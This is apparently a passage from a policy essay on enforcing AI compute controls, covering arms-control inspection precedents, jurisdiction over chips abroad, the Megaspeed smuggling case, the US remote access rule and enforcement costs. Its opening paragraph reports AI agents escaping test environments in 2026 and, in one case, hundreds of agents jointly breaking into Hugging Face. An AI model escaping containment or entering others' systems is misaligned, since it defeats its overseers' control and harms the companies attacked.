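The latest requests concern a more urgent matter. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. In one case, more than 700 OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. According to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* in Diário de Notícias, the Commission asked both companies on 6 November how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.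 The Commission was still analysing the replies to its August requests.

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations can follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. The Commission may also have to establish that the law applies, because lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

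These incidents were not breaches of a compute control, but the Commission would follow the same steps if it suspected a developer of hiding a run above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would probably ask for chip-hours and training data, then evaluate the model if the answers were inconsistent. A process that takes months is tolerable for a late notification, because the missing form does not make the model more dangerous and the developer can still file it. The same process would suit a ban on training much less well, because the run could finish before the Commission had read the first replies. Withdrawing the model from the European market would also do little if its developer had never meant to release it.

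### Inspections with a deadline

Arms-control agreements have tried to shorten the time between suspicion and access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. This voting rule is the opposite of the consensus rule in Scher and colleagues' draft.

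The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and has to let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. A state could therefore delay them by about five days, but it has to start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival. Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 hours. The state can cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer screens, but must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items are lawful. A similar rule could protect a developer's model and code, though inspectors of an AI cluster would often need to examine what the developer most wanted to hide.

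No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the short deadlines are untested against a state with something to hide. Governments may have feared that an unsuccessful inspection would embarrass them or that the accused state would demand one in return. A right to inspect that governments are afraid to use may deter very little. An AI agreement might do better to make some inspections routine, so that requesting one would seem less like an accusation.

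The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers had a slower procedure. If the IAEA asked to visit an undeclared site and could not agree on arrangements with Iran within 14 days, a joint commission had seven days to decide what Iran should do. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. The commission had eight members and needed five votes to decide, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

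Critics objected that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a site. Supporters replied that nuclear material is very hard to remove completely. In 2003, for example, inspectors waited months to take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, and the samples still contained traces of enriched uranium even though Iran had renovated the building. This argument is weaker for work without nuclear material, such as tests of conventional explosives for a bomb, which might leave little to find after three weeks.

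A forbidden training run is closer to the explosives tests in this respect, because erasing a log leaves no residue like uranium dust, although copies or backups may survive. In 24 days, 10,000 H100s could also complete about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times Scher and colleagues' limit. A 24-day procedure would therefore need a freeze from the first day.

### North Korea in 1993 and Iraq in 2003

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had produced less than 100 grams. The agency's chemical analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold undeclared waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium the country had made.

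On 9 February 1993, the IAEA requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military facilities. Later in February, the agency's board gave it another month to comply, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which in May asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

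The inspectors never got into the two sites. In 1994, North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor without letting them select and preserve the rods they needed, which destroyed much of the remaining evidence about past production. That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor and the reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring. The freeze lasted until 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

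The IAEA's procedure worked well as far as the request for an inspection, but then failed because refusal had no prompt and serious consequence. An agreement could avoid this by setting the consequence of refusal in advance, as the American 60-day rule does, though a country willing to bear it can still refuse.

It is less clear that immediate action would have been better. The US government considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korea could have retaliated against South Korea and killed an enormous number of people. An attack might also have missed any plutonium North Korea had already separated. The 1994 agreement left the dispute about past production unresolved, but it stopped the reactor from making more plutonium for eight years. This interim freeze was very valuable, even though nobody completed the verification it was supposed to make possible.

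UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under a Security Council resolution that gave the country a "final opportunity" to disarm. They carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of about 70. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The same day, the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take "months".

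The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. The American-led group that searched Iraq afterwards found no stockpiles of banned weapons, apart from chemical munitions from before 1991. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its stocks in 1991 and kept too few records to prove it. Its earlier lies had made many governments suspicious, so they were more likely to see the missing records as concealment.

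In the formula's terms, F was extremely large, and a few more months of inspections would probably have done little harm, because inspectors in the country would have made a secret weapons programme harder to run. If a mistaken invasion was ten times as bad as leaving real weapons in place, and the other assumptions for a prompt inspection held, then acting at once would have been best only if the probability that Iraq had the weapons was above about 98 per cent. Supporters of the invasion would have disputed the ratio. They also pointed out that Iraq was cooperating only because a large army stood at its borders, and that keeping the army there was expensive. This objection is fair, because k should include the cost of whatever makes the suspect cooperate.

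The two cases support different policies partly because the suspects behaved differently. North Korea refused access and used the time to destroy evidence, while Iraq admitted the inspectors, whose findings increasingly suggested it was innocent. An authority should therefore consider what happened at the last stage before deciding whether another is worth the delay.

Neither case shows how much time an authority would have with AI. A reactor takes years to build and leaves radioactive traces. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. Its owner could send it abroad in 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and could delete the training logs even faster. An inspector who arrived within the five days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows might find every chip in place but no record of what the chips had computed.

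Chips are much slower to move than data. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fills about 1,250 standard servers, each weighing more than 100 kilograms, and satellites or guards at the gate could see trucks leaving the site. A delay of several days would therefore harm an investigation of an undeclared facility less than an investigation of a forbidden run. For a forbidden run, the authority would need to have secured the logs and restricted the network by the time it told the operator of its suspicion.

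## Enforcement when chips, owner and user are in different countries

An American official who wants to inspect a data centre in Malaysia needs the Malaysian government's consent, even if US law covers every chip inside. Under international law, states have considerable freedom to make rules about conduct abroad, but they normally may not search, seize or arrest on another state's territory without its permission.

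The classic authority is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. The year before, a French steamer, the *Lotus*, had sunk a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and tried the French officer who had been on watch. France objected, but the court found that Turkey had broken no rule by applying its criminal law to him. The court also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore. Many lawyers now think the court allowed states to regulate too much, but the limit on enforcement abroad still holds.

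The United States can forbid a Singaporean company to move a chip from Malaysia to China, but it needs Malaysia's help to stop the shipment. Acting alone, it can arrest suspects who enter its territory, freeze money held in American banks and cut a company off from future chips. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, it can also order cloud providers within its jurisdiction to hand over data they hold abroad. These powers work well against companies that still need American goods or dollars, but less well against a buyer that already has its chips.

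### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

Territory is the simplest basis for legal jurisdiction, and it covers any chip that leaves an American port. The United States also uses nationality as a basis. In October 2022 it restricted what its citizens and companies, wherever they are, may do to support advanced chip-making in China. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) notes that these limits apply even when no product covered by US export rules is involved.

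Neither ground easily covers a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a distributor sells to a buyer in Singapore. The United States uses its foreign direct product rule for such cases, which applies US export law to foreign-made items that are the direct product of American software, technology or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that the item may contain no American parts and never enter the United States. Nearly all advanced chips depend on American design software or tools, so the rule covers almost the whole market. Morrison Foerster calls it a major development that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope for advanced chips while repealing most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

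BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May that license requirements also depend on where the customer is headquartered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to identify each customer's ultimate owner, because the control applies to the company whatever the destination.

A seller's government can also attach conditions to a sale. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) permits some chip exports to China if total shipments of the product to China and Macau are at most half of what the company ships for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. The buyer may accept these conditions, but its government has not consented to them, and American officials still cannot check compliance inside China without the Chinese government's permission.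 In practice, the penalty for a breach is the loss of future supplies.

The European Union enforces its rules through access to its market. The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the developer is established or trained the model. Most developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, whom the Commission can contact with questions. The Commission can fine the developer or withdraw the model without acting abroad. It has no comparable power over a developer that trains a model in another country and never offers it in Europe.

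### Megaspeed

The suspicions about Megaspeed involve at least five countries. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, the company began as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. It is headquartered in Singapore and placed its chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products.

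Much of the hardware seems to have come from the United States. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, which relays the New York Times investigation, cites trade records showing that most of Megaspeed's chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company that Washington had already penalised for supplying technology to the military. American investigators could therefore examine the first sale on their own, but they needed other governments' help to find out what happened afterwards.

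In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia because of doubts about the size of its purchases. Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and officials worried that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. The boxes were weak evidence of such a plan, since an honest company that had just taken delivery would have them too. Officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. They could not seize the equipment in Malaysia, and they passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia.

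Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025. Chakraborty's *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair* quotes the home affairs ministry as saying that police and customs were looking at possible false declarations in server purchases by several companies, including Megaspeed. They also investigated Megaspeed's then chief executive, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the authorities took her passport in 2025 and that the purchases included servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. US intelligence officials suspect her of working for the Chinese state, which Beijing denies. The Singapore ministry said it had not investigated her for espionage, and the suspicion is not evidence of where the chips went.

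Estimates of the amounts differ widely. One figure is the $2 billion of purchases. HeadTopics also relays a report by The Information that Huang Le's ties to Nvidia's then chief executive facilitated at least $7.5 billion of chip sales to China. The two figures may not count the same transactions, and neither is an official finding of how many chips Megaspeed diverted, if any.

Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had exported chips to China. In November 2026, it repeated that it takes US export law seriously and said it had hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. The Indian Express' *Nvidia's China loophole* reports that Huang Le left the company on 30 August 2025.

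Nvidia has also defended its customer, with a spokesman telling the New York Times that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of diversion, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier, so it was evidently less sure than the statement suggests, or at least more cautious. How much the visits prove depends on whether Nvidia's staff checked each chip's identity against the sales records, because smugglers have passed inspections with copied serial numbers. The same applies to the law firm's census, which Megaspeed is paying for.

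### Which country charges what

In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, an ordinary local offence, alleging that they had deceived suppliers of servers about who would ultimately use them. The home affairs minister put the servers' value at about $390 million and said they had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. Because the charges concern the alleged false statements, prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone broke American export law or that the servers reached China.

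The table compares this case with others that the United States and Singapore have pursued.

| Case | Country acting | Conduct at issue | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas smuggling network | United States | Smuggling at least $160 million of chips | One man and his company pleaded guilty |
| Supermicro employees | United States | Allegedly sending $2.5 billion of chips to a company that passed servers on to China | Indictment |
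| Three men accused over servers | Singapore | Allegedly deceiving suppliers about the final user | Fraud charges |
| Megaspeed | Singapore | Suspected false declarations | No charges as of mid-November 2026 |
| Megaspeed | United States | Suspected diversion | Criminal investigation, Entity List |

The Texas case ended in guilty pleas partly because American courts could reach the man and his company. A suspect abroad has to travel to the United States or be extradited to face trial there, and most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Lying to a supplier is a crime almost everywhere, but renting chips to a Chinese customer is not. A Malaysian operator that breached the US remote access rule would therefore probably be safe from extradition as long as it had not lied to anyone or broken local law.

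A country that helps another with enforcement can face retaliation. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States. China detained two Canadians within days and held them for more than 1,000 days, until Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors and went home. A small country with a large trade in Chinese goods might hesitate if the United States asks it to make a similar arrest.

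### The remote access rule

The US remote access rule avoids some of these difficulties because it works mainly through suppliers. Under its main provision, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran, as well as Cambodia and Lebanon.

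This threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. By National Law Review's calculation, a customer passes it with 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, or four full racks of its GB300 system. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and just over a year to reach 10²⁵. A Chinese company just below the threshold could therefore still train a fairly large model, but slowly.

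The provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Its wording does not cover chips in American data centres, because those chips have not been exported. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several sites if the sites work together over a network. The provision also covers access through an intermediary. Holland & Knight explain that if a firm from an unrestricted country rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the arrangement counts as access for the Chinese company.

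Suppliers have to ask the data centre about its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. This way, the United States gets information about Malaysian tenants without sending anyone to Malaysia. The burden of proof also falls on the supplier, which has good commercial reasons to believe its customer.

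There is an exception for recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the data centre may provide computing power only for that purpose. An enforcer would then have to find out what a cluster was computing, which is much harder than finding out who rented it.

A second provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the user is. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the supplier must report monthly. Holland & Knight describe a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. When deciding on licences for the five countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well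 its government works with American enforcers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status in the US export system.

### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US government power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents computing time receives none of these in the usual sense, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that the service was outside its rules. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 law to remote access, and that Congress has not passed it. Opponents can argue that BIS would not have supported the bill if it already had that power.

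BIS regulates the chip rather than the service. It treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer within the country, even if the chip does not move. American export law supports this reading, because it already defines such a transfer to include a change in an item's end use. BIS therefore has a reasonable argument against an operator that began serving a large Chinese customer after the rule took effect.

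The argument is weaker for an operator that has served the same Chinese customer for years, since the use has not changed. Such data centres have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observe that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. It is also unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

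BIS's claim that its 2023 "for an entity" control always covered data centres with a Chinese company as the main user is even more doubtful. Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about earlier deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed unnoticed for three years. Six months earlier, BIS had issued guidance saying that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using their chips if they were otherwise following the rules. BIS could rely on that condition, but a company could reasonably have read the guidance as permission.

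Courts may not settle this soon, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. The first real test could come when BIS penalises someone. BIS, which will have to enforce the rule, has also distanced itself from it, announcing it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, former Commerce official Christopher Padilla called this unprecedented and thought the public disagreement sent an ambiguous signal to companies and allies.

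### What other governments have done

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit before exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country, and to give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. Malaysian customs officers can therefore stop an unlicensed shipment to China under Malaysian law. The permit requirement doesn't affect chip rentals, since the chips stay where they are, but the planned disclosure of chip imports and power use would at least help officials see how much hardware each data centre has.

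Singapore's government has said it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does act against false declarations and against people who use Singapore to deceive suppliers. This position is sensible for a trading centre that wants to stay on good terms with both the United States and China, but it means Singapore may have no offence to prosecute if a buyer tells its supplier the truth and the supplier sells anyway.

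Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted organisations in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them. Since most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, its authorities can act at the point of production, before a seller in Singapore or Malaysia is involved.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American proposals to build tracking into exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The location checks that the American government wants for enforcement give the Chinese government a reason, or an excuse, to discourage its companies from buying the chips at all. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which neoclouds abroad must now run, could arouse the same suspicion.

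China also has laws for penalising companies that comply with foreign sanctions. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) named the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law as a likely means of retaliation when the first chip controls appeared. A data centre operator that evicted a Chinese tenant to comply with US controls could face a claim in a Chinese court, which matters if the operator has business or property in China.

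In October 2025 China adopted a version of the American technique of controlling exports of goods made abroad. It announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, even if these made up only 0.1 per cent of the value. It suspended the measure a month later as part of a trade truce. The episode weakens any argument by the United States that its rules set no precedent, because other countries control inputs that American companies need.

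### Acting alone or with the host

Unilateral enforcement is quick when the enforcer controls something the target needs. The United States can put a company on the Entity List without other governments' consent, and suppliers will mostly comply. But the mistakes and side effects fall on other countries. Holland & Knight note that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the main exemptions for foreign-designed chips, and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Malaysia and Singapore now need American licences partly because of what some companies did on their territory. Such governments may cooperate because they have to, but they also have a reason to look for other suppliers.

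Joint enforcement gives investigators access to evidence in other countries. Singapore's police can interview witnesses and obtain customs records, and Malaysian officials can open boxes in a Malaysian warehouse. Prosecutors usually need this kind of evidence to convict someone of diverting chips, and American officials cannot collect it alone. But any participating country whose consent is necessary can slow an investigation, and a host government that profits from data centres may be reluctant to find out who uses them.

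Megaspeed does not fit this contrast very well, because the least willing party seems to have been part of the American government. Singapore opened its investigation in February 2025, and its police took part in the site visit that June. Washington's decision on whether to list the company took another 17 months and needed no foreign consent. The Treasury, Pentagon, State Department and US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months, according to UA.News, and President Trump said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed it to avoid worsening relations with China.

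The two approaches work better together. A supplier's government can stop new deliveries on its own authority while the host establishes what happened to the chips already there. The American licensing policy for the five countries could encourage this, if good cooperation does make licences easier to get. The policy would work less well as a threat, because a host that fears punishment for every diversion it discovers has a reason not to look for diversions. The United States would be wiser to reward governments for reporting breaches, including embarrassing ones.

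None of this helps with data centres inside China, where the host country is also the suspect. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. As announced, neither the dialogue nor the channel gives one side a right to inspect the other's data centres, and there is no public evidence that the talks have covered verifying compute. If both governments agreed, one could still use the channel to ask the other privately about a suspected training run. The answer would be only the suspect's own account, but it could include specific claims to check against satellite images and chip records.

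## What enforcement costs and how the spending is justified

Most of the cost of enforcing compute controls is outside the enforcing agency's budget. The agency pays its own investigators and analysts, but chip makers and cloud companies pay to check their customers, and host governments pay for customs work and take the diplomatic risk. Lawful users lose computing time when a licence arrives late or an authority acts against the wrong company. A control that costs the US government little can be expensive for Malaysia or a small cloud company.

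### Who pays

The Chip Security Act would require companies, not the government, to prove that their chips are still in authorised locations. The CAIS Action Fund presents this as a strength of the bill, though companies would then have to bear the cost. How much they paid would depend on the Commerce Department because, as Rehman points out, the bill lets it choose among about four kinds of mechanism. Regular audits of every site would probably cost much more than software.

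Nvidia is already spending more on compliance. TechRadar reports that the company is creating the post of chief compliance officer, in addition to checking customers' sites and requiring foreign cloud companies to run its Fleet Intelligence software. These companies get the software free, but they have to install it and answer questions when a chip stops reporting.

CNAS (2025) argues that AI chip companies typically lack the defence industry's long experience of exporting sensitive goods, and that they and their distributors should check buyers much more carefully. It also suggests that BIS could require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or resells a controlled chip. Each notice would cost little, and together they would give BIS a record of the later sales that investigators now have trouble tracing. However, smugglers would file false notices or none at all, so honest resellers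 would do most of the paperwork.

Host states pay to enforce controls that another government asked for. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 servers that contained AI chips worth more than $12 million and had been declared as ordinary electronic goods. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, Malaysia had adopted its export controls on American AI chips at Washington's request. Malaysian taxpayers pay the officers who open the crates and the investigators who trace the shipment. Their government also risks annoying China, and stricter checks could slow the lawful cargo that makes the airport a useful transit point.

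For lawful users, the main cost is often delay. At a rental price of $2 an hour per H100, a data centre that waits 60 days for a licence for 1,000 chips loses up to $2.9 million in income. Holland & Knight explain that, under the November 2026 rule, chip factories and packaging firms need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer lacks approved or authorised status. An Israeli designer without that status could therefore lose months of production even if nobody suspects it of diversion.

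### The size of the agencies

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026. The money has to cover every product under the US export rules, so only part of it goes to AI chips. BIS stations about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2023 one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, BIS's whole budget would buy about 13,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025.

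Nuclear safeguards are the obvious comparison for an international system. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on them from its regular budget, plus voluntary contributions, and applies them at about 1,300 facilities and other locations. The regular budget spending works out to around €115,000 each. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, so an agency that spent the same on each would need between €39 million and €152 million a year.

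Lowering the threshold to 0.1 megawatts would cover 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and raise the estimate, by the same calculation, to between €1.2 billion and €3.5 billion. The real cost would rise less steeply, because the IAEA spends far more on a large reprocessing plant than on a small research reactor, and data centre inspectors would also concentrate on the largest sites. Even so, inspections would be expensive enough that a cap at 16 H100s would have to rely on cheap automatic checks.

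### Pings and inspections per dollar

CSET's cost study compares ping-based verification and physical inspection, the two methods that met its criteria for verifying a chip's location. Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each, it modelled both methods' costs and how many diverted chips they would be expected to detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET's companion article, *Tracking AI Chips: What Does It Cost?*, concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

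Some simple algebra helps to explain how one method could win so consistently. Let r be the share of chips that smugglers have diverted. A ping system that costs C dollars a year covers N chips and detects a share s of the diverted ones. An inspection costs v dollars, covers a site that should hold n chips, and detects a share t of those missing. The number of diverted chips found per dollar is then

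pings: r × s × N / C

inspections: r × t × n / v

Because r appears in both lines, it does not affect which method is better. Analysts whose estimates of the scale of smuggling differ by a factor of ten can therefore still agree on the ranking, provided inspectors choose sites at random.

In a hypothetical example, smugglers have diverted 1 per cent of all chips. A ping system costs $5 million a year, covers a million chips and detects half of the diverted ones. An inspection costs $20,000, covers a site with 2,000 chips and detects 80 per cent of those missing. The table changes one assumption at a time.

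| Assumption changed | Diverted chips found per $1 million, pings | Diverted chips found per $1 million, inspections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 |
| Smugglers divert 3 per cent of chips | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Each site holds only 200 chips | 1,000 | 80 |
| Pings detect 5 per cent of diverted chips instead of half | 100 | 800 |
| Inspectors have tips, and visit sites where diversion is five times as common | 1,000 | 4,000 |

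Pings easily outperform inspections when chips are spread over many small sites, because the software costs about the same regardless of the number of sites. Inspections do better if smugglers learn to defeat the pings, or if inspectors already have a good idea where to go. Since inspections never came out ahead in CSET's simulation, its scenarios must either have left out cases like these or made visits expensive enough to outweigh them. Even ten million simulations cannot test a possibility that the modellers excluded. The result is therefore a strong argument for using pings as a routine check on large numbers of chips, but a weaker one against an inspection that follows a tip.

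IAPS estimates that a scheme that measures delays with software alone would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is much less than a full enforcement programme could plausibly cost. Transformer gives a similar figure for the firmware update. Both figures are for a technical system, whereas CSET compared how many diverted chips two methods would find for the money spent.

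Responding to alarms also costs money. At the hardware failure rate that Avellar cites, 0.45 per cent a year, about 4,500 of a million legitimately held chips would break each year and stop replying. Even if repair records explained 99 per cent of these failures, inspecting the other 45 chips at $20,000 a visit would cost $900,000 a year, nearly as much as IAPS expects the software to cost over several years.

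### Deterrence

The number of chips that inspectors find is a poor measure of what enforcement achieves, because a programme that deterred everyone would find none. Suppose a violator gains G if nobody catches it and loses P if someone does. If the chance of being caught and punished is d, cheating has an expected value of

(1 − d) × G − d × P

This is negative, so a violator who cares only about the expected result will comply, when

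d > G / (G + P)

If the penalty is three times the gain from a violation, a 25 per cent chance of punishment is enough to deter it. An authority can therefore deter violations at every site while inspecting only some of them.

The formula assumes that a violator who is caught loses the gain. Smugglers lose it if customs officers seize the chips, but a developer that has already copied an illegally trained model may keep the gain. Compliance then requires d to be greater than G/P, which is 33 per cent for the same penalty. If P is smaller than G, even certain detection is not enough to secure compliance.

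This reasoning belongs to the theory of inspection games, which began with work on arms control. In 1962 Melvin Dresher of RAND modelled an inspector who had fewer inspections than the other side had opportunities to cheat. Rudolf Avenhaus, a mathematician who worked on nuclear safeguards, later developed the theory with Morton Canty, Bernhard von Stengel, Shmuel Zamir and others.

One of their results matters for budgets. Suppose the authority and the operator each decide without knowing the other's choice, inspections are perfect, and P is three times G. An inspection costs the authority 1 unit, and catching a breach saves it 20. If operators never cheated, the authority would stop inspecting to save money, and operators would then gain by cheating. In equilibrium, the authority inspects 25 per cent of the time and the operator cheats 5 per cent of the time (1 divided by 20). But if the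 authority can announce in advance that it will inspect slightly more than 25 per cent of the time, and operators believe it, their best choice is always to comply.

The authority must keep paying for inspections that find nothing. This is politically difficult because a successful programme can look the same to a legislature as a pointless one. A multi-year budget or a treaty that fixes the number of inspections would make the authority's announced inspection plans easier to believe.

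AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) makes this case in practical terms, arguing that location checks would direct BIS's limited staff to the right places and raise the risk for smugglers. It is hard to say how far d is from the necessary level, because the alleged diversions that Epoch AI lists come to about 45 per cent of its median estimate of all smuggling but less than a fifth of its upper estimate. Some detected cases may also go unpunished. If only half of them led to a penalty, even a 45 per cent detection rate would give a d of about 23 per cent, and the penalty would have to be about 3.4 times the gain.

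### Shell companies and states

Suppose a smuggler expects a $2 million profit on a $10 million shipment. US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction, so an established company could lose the chips and another $20 million. A shell company has no other assets to seize, and if its customer paid in advance, the customer bears the loss of the chips. The shell's owners might lose only the $200,000 they spent setting it up.

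| Who is caught | Loss if caught | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Established company, fined the maximum and losing the chips | $30 million | 6% |
| Company that loses only the chips | $10 million | 17% |
| Shell company whose customer paid in advance | $0.2 million | 91% |
| State that nobody can punish | nothing | 100% |

Fines and seizures are therefore unlikely to deter shell companies unless investigators can reach the people behind them. Investigators could reach Alan Hao Hsu, the Houston businessman in the Texas smuggling case, whose operation exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, investigators say that more than $50 million in transfers from China funded the operation, so buyers carried at least some of the risk. The US government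 has seized over $50 million in chips and cash from the wider network. That could exceed the profit on $160 million of sales, but the smuggling had already gone on for months.

The Malaysian seizures are less encouraging. Officials suspect that the group behind the October shipment also tried to move 72 servers, worth about $13 million, through the same airport in June. Tom's Hardware reports that officials link the group to at least five cases. If the officials are right, the smugglers tried again within five months of losing $13 million of goods. Either enough of their other shipments got through to cover the loss, or somebody else paid for it.

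When buyers use shell companies, authorities can penalise the supplier instead. CSIS notes the allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Because TSMC can't disappear overnight as a front company can, the threat of a fine gives it a strong reason to find out who its customers are. The costs are compliance work and the sales lost when a cautious supplier turns away lawful but unfamiliar buyers.

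Business partners can also penalize a company. According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. The US government put Megaspeed on the Entity List seven months later. A cloud company with real customers has more to lose from a partner's decision like this than a shell company does. However, a landlord needs much less evidence than a court, and Megaspeed has not been convicted of anything.

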